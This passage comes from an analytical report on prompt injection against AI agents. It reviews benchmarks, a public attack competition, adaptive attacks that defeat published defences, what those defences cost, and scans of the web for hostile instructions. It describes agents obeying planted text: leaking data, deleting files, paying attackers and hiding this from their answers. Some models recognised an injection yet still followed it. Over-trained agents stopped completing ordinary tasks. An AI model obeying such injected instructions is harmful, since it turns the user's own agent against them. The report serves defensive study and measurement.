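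A criminal has little reason to prefer a long attack. If, for illustration, each step works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a two-step attack succeeds 64 per cent of the time and a five-step attack 33 per cent. Extra steps are worthwhile only if they bring in enough additional victims or money to make up for the lower success rate. In the case with the clearest financial loss, somebody used a three-stage attack to talk Freysa, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, into paying out about $47,000.

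### Whether "prompt injection" is still the right name

Brodt and colleagues argue that the name "prompt injection" has become too narrow. The comparison with SQL injection suggests that the damage stays near the database and that a good enough input filter would solve the problem. But an injected prompt can also, for example, remain in memory, copy itself or operate a device in someone's home. The researchers prefer to treat these attacks as a kind of malware called promptware, which they define broadly as any text, image or sound that manipulates a model into malicious activity.

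The argument for keeping the old name is that the underlying weakness has not changed, and Brodt and colleagues describe it much as earlier writers did. A model that reliably ignored strangers' instructions would have stopped Morris II, SpAIware and the calendar invitation at the first stage. David C also rejects the comparison with SQL injection but keeps the name, so the comparison can be corrected without renaming the attack.

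Explaining every attack by a single flaw can also go too far. Constantin wrote in July 2026 that four recent attacks on agents, from the one on Claude for Chrome to poisoned memory, all exploited the same flaw. But the Chrome extension failed because of an ordinary programming error: it didn't check whether a click was genuine. The term "prompt injection" also doesn't fit the misplaced preference in *Is it my preference?* well, since the post doesn't have to contain any instructions.

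"Promptware", by contrast, covers too much. The 36 cases include ArtPrompt, a jailbreak that disguises words as pictures made of typed characters to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Calling ArtPrompt malware puts it in the same class as a worm. It seems more useful to keep "prompt injection" for how the attacker gets in and to describe separately what the attacker does afterwards, as people do when they distinguish a phishing email from the ransomware it delivers.

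The stronger argument for a new name concerns defence. Brodt and colleagues found many defences against the first two stages but only three kinds against lateral movement, three against remote control and none against reconnaissance. They want developers to assume that hostile text will get in and to make the later stages harder. Microsoft's 2023 restriction on images in Bing Chat already took this approach. It blocked a route for stealing data but did not make the model better at recognising instructions from outsiders.

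## Controlled tests of agents and of their defences

Controlled tests estimate how often an attack succeeds (s in the earlier formula) by attacking the same agents many times under the same conditions. They can also show whether, and by how much, a defence makes an agent worse at its job.

### How a test is built

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent, and this month's amount is in an email from the landlord. The tester gives the agent a simulated mailbox and bank account, and adds an instruction to the email to pay an attacker's account. After the run, a program checks whether the agent paid the landlord and whether it paid the attacker.

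Testers report the attack success rate alongside the share of user tasks the agent completes, preferably both with and without an attack. Both measures are needed because an agent that gave up whenever an email looked odd would never send money to an attacker, but it would also fail to complete the user's tasks. Refusing is enough against a jailbreak, where the request itself is harmful. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that in a prompt injection the user's request is legitimate, and the text that carries the attack arrives with information the agent needs.

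Two tests from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, established this kind of work. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, had 1,054 cases. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covered 30 models and that 24 per cent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4 when the model was prompted to alternate between reasoning and acting. InjecAgent planted its attack text through a single channel and scored a model's responses, not the work of a complete agent. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has an agent carry out tasks of several steps in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel and banking. A November 2026 paper by He and colleagues still used it, running 97 of its user tasks. Its ready-made attacks make results easy to reproduce but can also make a defence look better than it is.

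### Skills, email and web pages

An agent is supposed to follow a skill, so a malicious instruction in a skill is harder to recognise than a command in an email. Attackers have already put malicious skills in public registries. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to such skills. One of the four researchers works for Snyk, which sells security tools.

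Researchers planted hostile instructions in 23 skills and paired them with ordinary requests to make 202 test cases. In 76 cases the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to delete the user's files. In the other 126, whether the instruction was harmful depended on the circumstances. For example, an instruction to copy finished documents to an outside server could be part of a company's backup policy or an attempt to steal them.

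For the ambiguous cases, the researchers varied what the agent knew about the rules. With no guidance, the share of cases in which agents followed the instruction ranged from 41 per cent with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 79 per cent with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Not all of these are clearly failures, since the agent had no reason to think the backup was forbidden. Warning the agent that the action broke the rules usually lowered the rate, but agents still carried out some of the attacks, and those are much clearer failures.

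The plainly harmful instructions are less open to dispute. The second column below gives the share of attacks that worked at least once in five varied runs. It covers 36 attacks, compared with 82 in the first column, so the two are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Succeeded in a single run | Succeeded at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
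| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |

ClawSafety, by Wei and colleagues, tests the personal assistant OpenClaw in simulated jobs in software, finance, healthcare, law and systems operations. In each case, the agent did more than 40 turns of ordinary work before it encountered hostile text in a skill, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. There were 120 cases, eight for each combination of job and attack channel. The researchers ran each case three times and recorded the majority outcome.

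| Model in OpenClaw | Overall | Web page | Email | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Attacks through skills succeeded most often against every model, and attacks through web pages least often. Web pages may still be the better choice for a criminal, because they may reach many more targets. Anyone can put up a web page, while a skill works only on people who install it.

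Results also varied with the kind of harm. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a password or destroyed anything, whereas GPT-5.1 did so in 60 to 63 per cent of the cases that tested for these harms. But Sonnet 4.6 gave away data in 65 per cent of the cases that tested for that. All these rates are for a well-prepared attacker, because Wei and colleagues had refined their hostile text against leading models beforehand.

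They also ran Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent programs. Attacks succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time in Nanobot and 45.8 per cent in NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, compared with 40.0 per cent in OpenClaw. The sandbox didn't lower the rate, perhaps because the test counted some attacks that a sandbox wouldn't prevent, such as getting the attacker's false information into a draft email.

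The comparison between programs is also questionable. With 40 cases per channel and one outcome per case, each channel's rate should be a multiple of 2.5 per cent. Several of the rates for Nanobot and NemoClaw are not, so the researchers seem to have scored those runs differently or used fewer cases.

### A public competition

A small research team may miss attacks that a crowd would find. Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing, runs competitions in which members of the public attack agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025 with 22 models. The UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it.

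*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that dealt only with indirect prompt injection. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with $40,000 in prizes. Some of the researchers work for companies whose models were included. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, usually, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

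Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 per cent of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The correlation between capability and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance, so more capable models were not reliably safer.

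Participants could read the whole conversation before they attacked, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant usually has neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates they measured as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

The researchers later reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who gets past the strongest model may therefore be able to reuse the same attack on others, which lowers c.

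### Why rates from different tests don't compare

ClawSafety's lowest overall rate, 40 per cent, is almost five times the competition's highest. This doesn't mean that its agents were five times as vulnerable, because ClawSafety used attacks that its makers had already refined, while the competition counted every participant's failed experiments. When Dziemian and colleagues changed only the choice of attacks, rerunning 2,679 that had already worked on at least one model, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5 to 45 per cent and the rate for Opus 4.5 from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent.

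The measured success rate also depends on how a test defines success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of the competition's attempts, but roughly half of those attempts didn't count as successes because its answer failed other requirements, such as concealment. Counting every harmful action as a success would have almost doubled the rate.

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate of attacks by several percentage points. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, a language model judged 19.6 per cent of the attacks successful, while fixed checks on the agents' runs gave a rate of 15.4 per cent.

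Models rank differently from one test to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition, where OpenAI's models were among the more robust, but it did better than GPT-5.1 in ClawSafety. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.5 ranked first in the competition, followed by Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but in Skill-Inject's plainly harmful cases Haiku ranked first and Sonnet last. For a company choosing a model, a test that resembles what its agent will do is therefore more useful, since a good rank in another setting may not carry over.

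### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt fails 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63 per cent. In general, for n attempts with success rate s:

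chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

At the 0.5 per cent attack success rate recorded for Opus 4.5 in the competition, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 1,000 attempts a 99 per cent chance. The calculation is the same whether someone attacks one agent 100 times or 100 similar agents once each. Small samples also provide limited reassurance, because even if 200 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent.

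Real attempts are rarely independent, however. VentureBeat reports figures from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached that level after about eight. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt, so repeating an attack on a resistant one gains little.

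Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern in Skill-Inject. If five attempts, each with a 15.9 per cent chance of success, were independent, at least one would succeed 58 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 16.7 per cent. The two measured rates come from different sets of attacks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate what repetition achieves against a single target. Repetition still matters, since Opus 4.6's rate more than quadrupled, and with Anthropic's safeguards switched on it still reached 57.1 per cent by the 200th attempt.

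The setting mattered even more than repetition. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed.

### Attackers who know the defence

Developers often test a new defence against a list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapted to them. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them.

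Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, succeeded 2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, but 96 per cent of the time once attackers adapted to the defence. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1 per cent to more than 95 per cent. In a selection of scenarios, participants in an online competition collectively found a successful attack for every scenario, while the researchers' automated search found one for 69 per cent.

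These results undermine claims that a defence makes an agent secure. They are weaker evidence about crime, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and tested only whether a defence could fail, not how much it would cost to defeat. A filter that a well-funded team can beat may still make attacking agents less profitable than phishing, and the researchers accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attackers.

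### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers can also adapt by attacking their own agents automatically, collecting the attacks that work and training the agents to resist them. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported on 20 November that He and colleagues had found that a larger collection of attacks does not necessarily give better protection.

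He and colleagues ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 per cent of tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5 per cent.

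Both agents in the comparison were trained, so the result doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than no training would have. The test was also small. The percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. They repeated the comparison with another training method and another model. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but in all except the first, the difference was only one or two tasks.

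The researchers' explanation is more convincing than the count of three out of four. Once a tool has found a trick that works, it can earn its reward on the next task by repeating it. Both tools include a check for variety, but the checks compare wording, so a tool can pass by rephrasing the same attack. An agent trained on thousands of rephrasings may learn to resist only a few kinds of attack. He and colleagues estimated how much of a set of unseen attacks each tool's collection could account for, and for both tools the figure stopped rising early.

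They then built a tool that earns an extra reward for finding a new kind of attack. It produced 8,299 working attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. With these attacks, the same training method brought the worst rate down to 20 per cent. A large collection of attacks is therefore not harmful if it is varied.

Their full system, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. In tests on three models, attacks that adjusted over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. That is a good result, but the test doesn't meet the standard that Nasr and colleagues set, because the attacks were written by a small model with no instructions specific to PIPETTE.

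### What each defence costs

He and colleagues also compared existing defences on Qwen3-4B in AgentDojo. The table shows each defence's average over five kinds of fixed attack. The last column gives the success rates that Nasr and colleagues reached against the same defences with adaptive attacks. They used other models and sometimes other tests, so the column is only a rough guide to how much protection remains.

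| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | – |
| Spotlighting (marks off outside text) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% | Over 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | Over 90% |
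| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 71% |
| MELON (runs the task again as a check) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% | 76–95% |
| CaMeL (plans before reading outside text) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% | Not tested |

Training an agent to resist attacks requires no extra software when it runs, but may make it worse at ordinary work. The agent can learn to stop whenever it reads something that sounds like an order, as many harmless emails do. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy recorded examples of safe behaviour, the share of tasks it completed with no attacker present fell from 40 per cent to about 16 per cent. PIPETTE avoided this loss in their tests, where Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of its tasks, slightly more than before.

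A filter that flags an email usually discards all of it, including whatever the user needed. This is why the agent completed far fewer tasks under attack with PromptGuard than with no defence, even though PromptGuard stopped most of the fixed attacks. Filters also struggle when the same instruction can be legitimate or hostile. Schmotz and colleagues used language models to screen skills. The models approved between 88 and 99 per cent of the clean skills and caught most of the hostile ones, but many of the models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions the stated policy explicitly allowed.

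Automated tests reveal little about approval prompts, because nobody is there to answer them. In ClawSafety, for example, the agent works alone throughout. Approval prompts also take up the user's time and attention. Reading the agent's final answer is a poor substitute for them, because the agent has already acted by then, and the competition produced thousands of attacks that didn't show in the answer.

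**Limits on permissions** mainly lower v, the value of a successful attack, so success rates may not show their benefit. They also reduce what the agent can do for its user. Schmotz and colleagues recommend giving each skill only the permissions it needs, which would preserve more of the agent's usefulness but require somebody to decide what those permissions are.

**Separating planning from untrusted data.** CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan. The other reads the emails and web pages but has no tools, so malicious instructions in them can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences in the table, but it moderately reduced the number of tasks completed.

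The method suits a request such as paying the rent, where the steps are known in advance and only the amount is missing. It suits coding agents less well, because an agent asked to fix whatever an error report describes can't make a complete plan before reading the report. Schmotz and colleagues point out that skills pose a similar difficulty, because the user installs a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions.

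### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic breaks down the attack success rates it publishes by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, as it did for Opus 4.6. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the model's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks in coding, compared with 2.09 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. The company described Sonnet 5 as an improvement on Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting prompt injection.

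The coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so the meaning of the 0.41 per cent depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If it counts attempts, and they were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the true chance would be lower. On the same assumptions, the chance for Opus 4.8 would be over 98 per cent, so the newer model is an improvement whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios.

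Outside tests give some idea of progress at Google and OpenAI. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. In Skill-Inject, they succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and 18.3 per cent against GPT-5.2, but that difference doesn't measure progress alone, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini is a smaller model for coding.

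None of these figures describes the newest models. Google and OpenAI have replaced the models above, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November. Newer models may well resist attacks better, but Opus 4.6's results in coding and in a graphical interface show that resistance can vary greatly with what the agent is doing.

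## Measurements of hostile instructions on the public web

Controlled tests show how agents respond to hostile instructions, but not how often agents encounter them outside the laboratory. The public web is the easiest place to look for these instructions because anyone can search it. In 2026, five groups published counts or collections of instructions aimed at AI systems. All five found real examples, but none of their measurements identified a victim.

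### Eight pages in a million

The most detailed count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages every month. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, drawn from earlier research and expanded with variant wordings.

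The search produced 27,860 matches, more than half of them harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection contain the same phrases as attacks. Two reviewers grouped matches with similar text and surroundings, opened representative pages in a browser and judged whether the text gave a machine an instruction or merely quoted one. They accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display. This rule is sensible because nobody publishes tutorials in headers, but it means that nobody checked the context of nearly half of the confirmed instances.

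The reviewers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Those pages make up about 8 in every million of the 1.2 billion total. At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one about every three and a half years. But agents don't open pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains but higher rates on job and shopping sites, including some popular ones. People may well send agents to those kinds of sites.

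The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They searched only for servers that matched suspicious phrases, so these results add examples but can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are.

### Who wrote them

In the crawl, website operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the instructions themselves. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that platforms host for other people, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. The remaining 1.8 per cent, or 220 instructions, were in comments, forum posts and similar contributions. The Reddit comment used to take over Comet in Brave's demonstration belongs to this smallest group.

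The number of people who wrote these instructions is probably much lower than any of the totals. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 instructions by wording into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95 per cent of the instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Six of the ten most common templates were each found on five hosts or fewer, and one request for a story appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the combined data, nearly always on only one page per host. That looks more like the result of one operator with many servers, or one piece of shared software, than of a thousand separate decisions.

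In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security vendor Forcepoint, Sewani interpreted such repetition differently, writing that shared templates suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues examined far more repetition and saw no evidence of coordination. People also copy well-known phrases from one another without any organisation, so repetition alone can't show whether the attacks are organised.

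### What they were for

The table gives the aims that Khodayari and colleagues assigned after reading groups of similar instructions. One instruction can have several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Aim | Instructions | Share of 15,387 | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
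| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replacing the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but a site owner who tells a scraper (a program that collects text automatically) to produce random numbers may well be defending the site. One of their examples of data protection contains a request for random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains a model on the text. The 8,894 disruptive instructions are therefore not a count of attacks in the ordinary sense.

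Attempts to steal data were very rare. The 13 found, which asked for things like a model's confidential instructions or secret keys, were on 10 pages. Even if all 10 came from the crawl, that is less than one page in 100 million. Another 157 instructions tried to make the model reading the page run commands, some of them destructive. The predicted shift toward theft and control had barely reached the public web by October 2025, though the 1,521 promotional instructions fit the expectation that altering answers would remain profitable.

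Most of the instructions were also older than the agents that could have done much with them. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the 9,676 pages and found copies of 8,620 from about October 2024. Of these, 5,672 (66 per cent) already contained an instruction. Anthropic released computer use that same month, and Comet and ChatGPT agent came nine months later, so the people who wrote these instructions can hardly have been responding to assistants that act in a user's accounts. They were more likely taking part in an older conflict between websites and the companies that scrape them, and the study identifies crawlers and scrapers as the main targets. This method can't measure growth, however, because it leaves out every page whose owner removed an instruction before October 2025.

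### Whether models obeyed

To see what the instructions could do, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats: plain text, its HTML, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read every answer from the 5,200 trials.

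Models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 3.9 per cent for plain text, 1.1 per cent for both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2 per cent for full responses. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models reading plain text. The researchers' explanation for the plain-text results is that converting a page to plain text removes the signs that the instruction was hidden, so it looks like any other paragraph to the model.

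This is plausible, but the comparison between formats has two weaknesses. First, models failed to produce a usable answer in about 20 per cent of the HTML trials and 26 per cent of the full-response trials, because the input was too long for some of them. These failures don't show whether the model would have obeyed the instruction. Second, only the full response includes the headers, which contained about half of the 15,387 instructions. Any header instruction among the 100 would have been missing from the other three formats, so some of those trials may have contained no instruction.

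The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, pointed out the instruction in a quarter of their trials, more often than the open models did. In six trials across the whole experiment, a model identified the instruction as an injection but still followed it.

Hostile web pages succeeded far more often in ClawSafety than in the web trials. However, ClawSafety's researchers had refined their text beforehand, while most site owners had written one crude line for any machine that read the page. The web trials also gave the models no tools, so they can't show whether a model that obeyed would have deleted a file or made a payment.

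### From pranks to scams

Google's scan, published in April 2026, used several monthly editions of the same archive. Software first picked out pages with familiar phrases. Google's model Gemini then judged whether the suspicious text looked out of place on the page, and people checked what remained.

Google sorted the instructions it found by purpose. Some were pranks, such as telling the assistant to change its tone. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading. Google treated some as helpful because the site's author only wanted AI summaries to include relevant context. The malicious instructions tried to steal or destroy data. The attempts to steal data were few and simple, and the example Google published was a site author's experiment. The attempts to destroy data included commands to delete the files on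 a user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work.

Google also reported no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published during 2025. This is evidence of a delay between publication and use. Working methods had been public for months and anyone could have copied them onto a web page, but few people seem to have done so.

Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the clearest attempt at crime in *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026. In December 2025 the group had reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. Unlike a prankster, the advertiser stood to make money and had put some effort into the attack. The attack needed no access to anyone's mailbox or computer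 because it tried to abuse the reviewer's power to approve advertisements. The victims would have been the people who then saw the advertisement.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an AI reviewer in actual use, although in a heading it called this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertisement review.

The same report describes 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing instructions and rates attacks on a four-level scale. Nonsense output is rated low, biased hiring or reviews medium, scams and unauthorised payments high, and destroying data or leaking secrets critical. Unit 42 bases the rating on what the instruction's author intended because defenders seldom see which attempts succeed. This can produce odd ratings, since a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to delete its database is critical, although it may be a joke, while the advertisement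 for the glasses is only high.

Unit 42 describes 12 further cases, including pages written to make an agent buy running shoes, take out a subscription, donate money or send $5,000 to a stranger. Sewani's ten cases, which Forcepoint published on 22 April, include a page with the $5,000 instruction that Unit 42 also describes, so adding the two collections would count that page twice.

Sewani considers the $5,000 page a ready-to-use weapon because it specifies the amount, the account and the steps. That may be right, but a prank or an experiment would explain the page about as well. The author made little effort to hide, since the account has the same name as one of the two websites where Unit 42 found the text. Another of Sewani's cases, listed as the theft of a software key, mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking game. A third tells AI systems to credit the site's author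 and mention his consulting work. Sewani calls all these people attackers and writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the report documents only the pages, not any agent acting on them.

### Two reports of growth

Google found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the number of pages behind this figure or any adjustment for the size of the archive, whose monthly editions vary between two and three billion pages. The importance of the rise depends on the starting number. Khodayari and colleagues' figures for data theft and planted commands total 170 instructions. If Google had started from a similar number, a 32 per cent rise would add about 54. One website can repeat a single template on hundreds of pages, so a rise of that size could occur without any new attackers.

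Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) shows a much steeper rise. Check Point, which sells tools that screen the text going into AI systems, saw its detections of long malicious prompts rise roughly fivefold between March and May 2026. These approached 1 per cent of the prompts it observed in May, which implies about 0.2 per cent in March. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed broadly stable.

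Check Point inferred a rise in indirect prompt injection from prompt length, having found more detections among long prompts. A prompt that includes a web page or a document is longer than one a person types, so a rise in indirect injection would produce this pattern, but so would a change in customers' habits. Check Point notes in the same report that prompts had grown as companies adopted agents, which pass large blocks of outside content to their models. Longer inputs contain more text that a detector might flag, including harmless articles about prompt injection, even if nobody has planted anything new.

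Check Point Research's summary says only that the pattern "suggests" indirect prompt injection is becoming more relevant in practice. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a promotional page, omits that qualification and announces in a headline that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold. An article on Check Point's blog gives the figure and then lists the products the company sells against such attacks.

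### Why the studies sound different

| Source | What it examined | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion archived pages | October 2025 | About 8 pages per million |
| Google | Several editions of the same archive | November 2025 to February 2026 | Malicious category up 32% |
| Unit 42 | Records from its own monitoring | Published March 2026 | 22 techniques and an attempted advertising scam |
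| Sewani | Live sites flagged by Forcepoint's monitoring | Published April 2026 | 10 cases |
| Check Point Research | Prompts its products observed | March to May 2026 | Long detections up fivefold |

The figures of eight pages per million and 1 per cent of long prompts can both be correct, because a crawl counts a page once, whether or not anyone visits it, while a security company's records depend on what its customers and its own scanners encounter. If 10,000 agents open the same hostile page, the crawl still counts one page, but the company could record 10,000 detections.

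The instructions also differ between the two kinds of source. In Unit 42's records, 37.8 per cent of the instructions were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236 of theirs, or 1.5 per cent, were visible to a human reader. Data destruction made up 14.2 per cent of the aims in Unit 42's records, whereas commands of every kind made up 1 per cent of the instructions in the academic study. Unit 42 didn't publish the totals behind its percentages, so 14.2 per cent could mean a dozen pages or thousands.

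Much of the remaining disagreement is about wording. All five sources count attempts, but "weaponized" and "operational" sound as if the attempts succeeded. An "attacker" may be a swindler or a blogger who dislikes scrapers. Check Point cites the academic study by Khodayari and colleagues as evidence that these attacks have moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use", but the researchers conclude that prompt injection on web pages is "not yet a dominant threat", though common enough to deserve attention.

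Hostile instructions are hard even to define. Unit 42's article opens by telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. This directive is there to protect the reader, but a search that ignored purpose might count it as hostile.

### What these searches miss

A search for known phrases can miss instructions that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because it leaves out disguised instructions, instructions inside images and most of those in languages other than English. A crawler can also miss instructions if a site shows AI agents a different page. Some of the apparent findings result from the search method. For example, 99 per cent of the instructions in the study tell the model to abandon its current task, but many of the search phrases were commands to do that.

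The same problem affects Google's conclusion that the attempts were unsophisticated. Its first filter selected pages with popular phrases, so it would have missed attackers who knew to avoid them. The absence of the 2025 data-theft prompts is better evidence, since Google could recognise those known texts, but it doesn't rule out newer ones.

A language model can recognise an instruction that matches no known phrase, but running one over a billion pages is expensive, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that the text under inspection might manipulate the model. Google used Gemini only after a phrase search had reduced the number of pages. This made the work manageable, but the process could still miss instructions that matched none of the search phrases.

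The largest gap is in the sources searched. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. It also has no access to email, calendars, private code repositories or companies' internal documents. EchoLeak arrived by email, GeminiJack could use a shared document or an invitation, and Agentjacking used an error report, so none of these attacks would have left anything in a web archive.

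Criminals had begun to use at least one of these channels by May 2026, when Check Point Research noted phishing campaigns whose messages contained hidden instructions meant to get them past AI-powered email filters. Like the attempt on the advertisement reviewer, these instructions targeted a system that decides what people will see. A phishing gang has good reason to try this in email, where it already has a list of victims and a way to make money from them. If it put the same text on a public page, it would have to wait for a suitable agent to visit, and any researcher could find the evidence.

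## Confirmed attacks on agents and their users

Neither the web measurements nor the researchers' demonstrations identified a victim. A stricter standard counts an attack as confirmed only if an outside party acted without authorisation and the affected company, the software's maintainers or an investigator documented what happened. Failed attacks can count. Plugin4Shell doesn't qualify, because the only known attacks were the researchers' own. The advertisement for military glasses doesn't either, because Unit 42 documented the web page but no company whose AI reviewer had read it.

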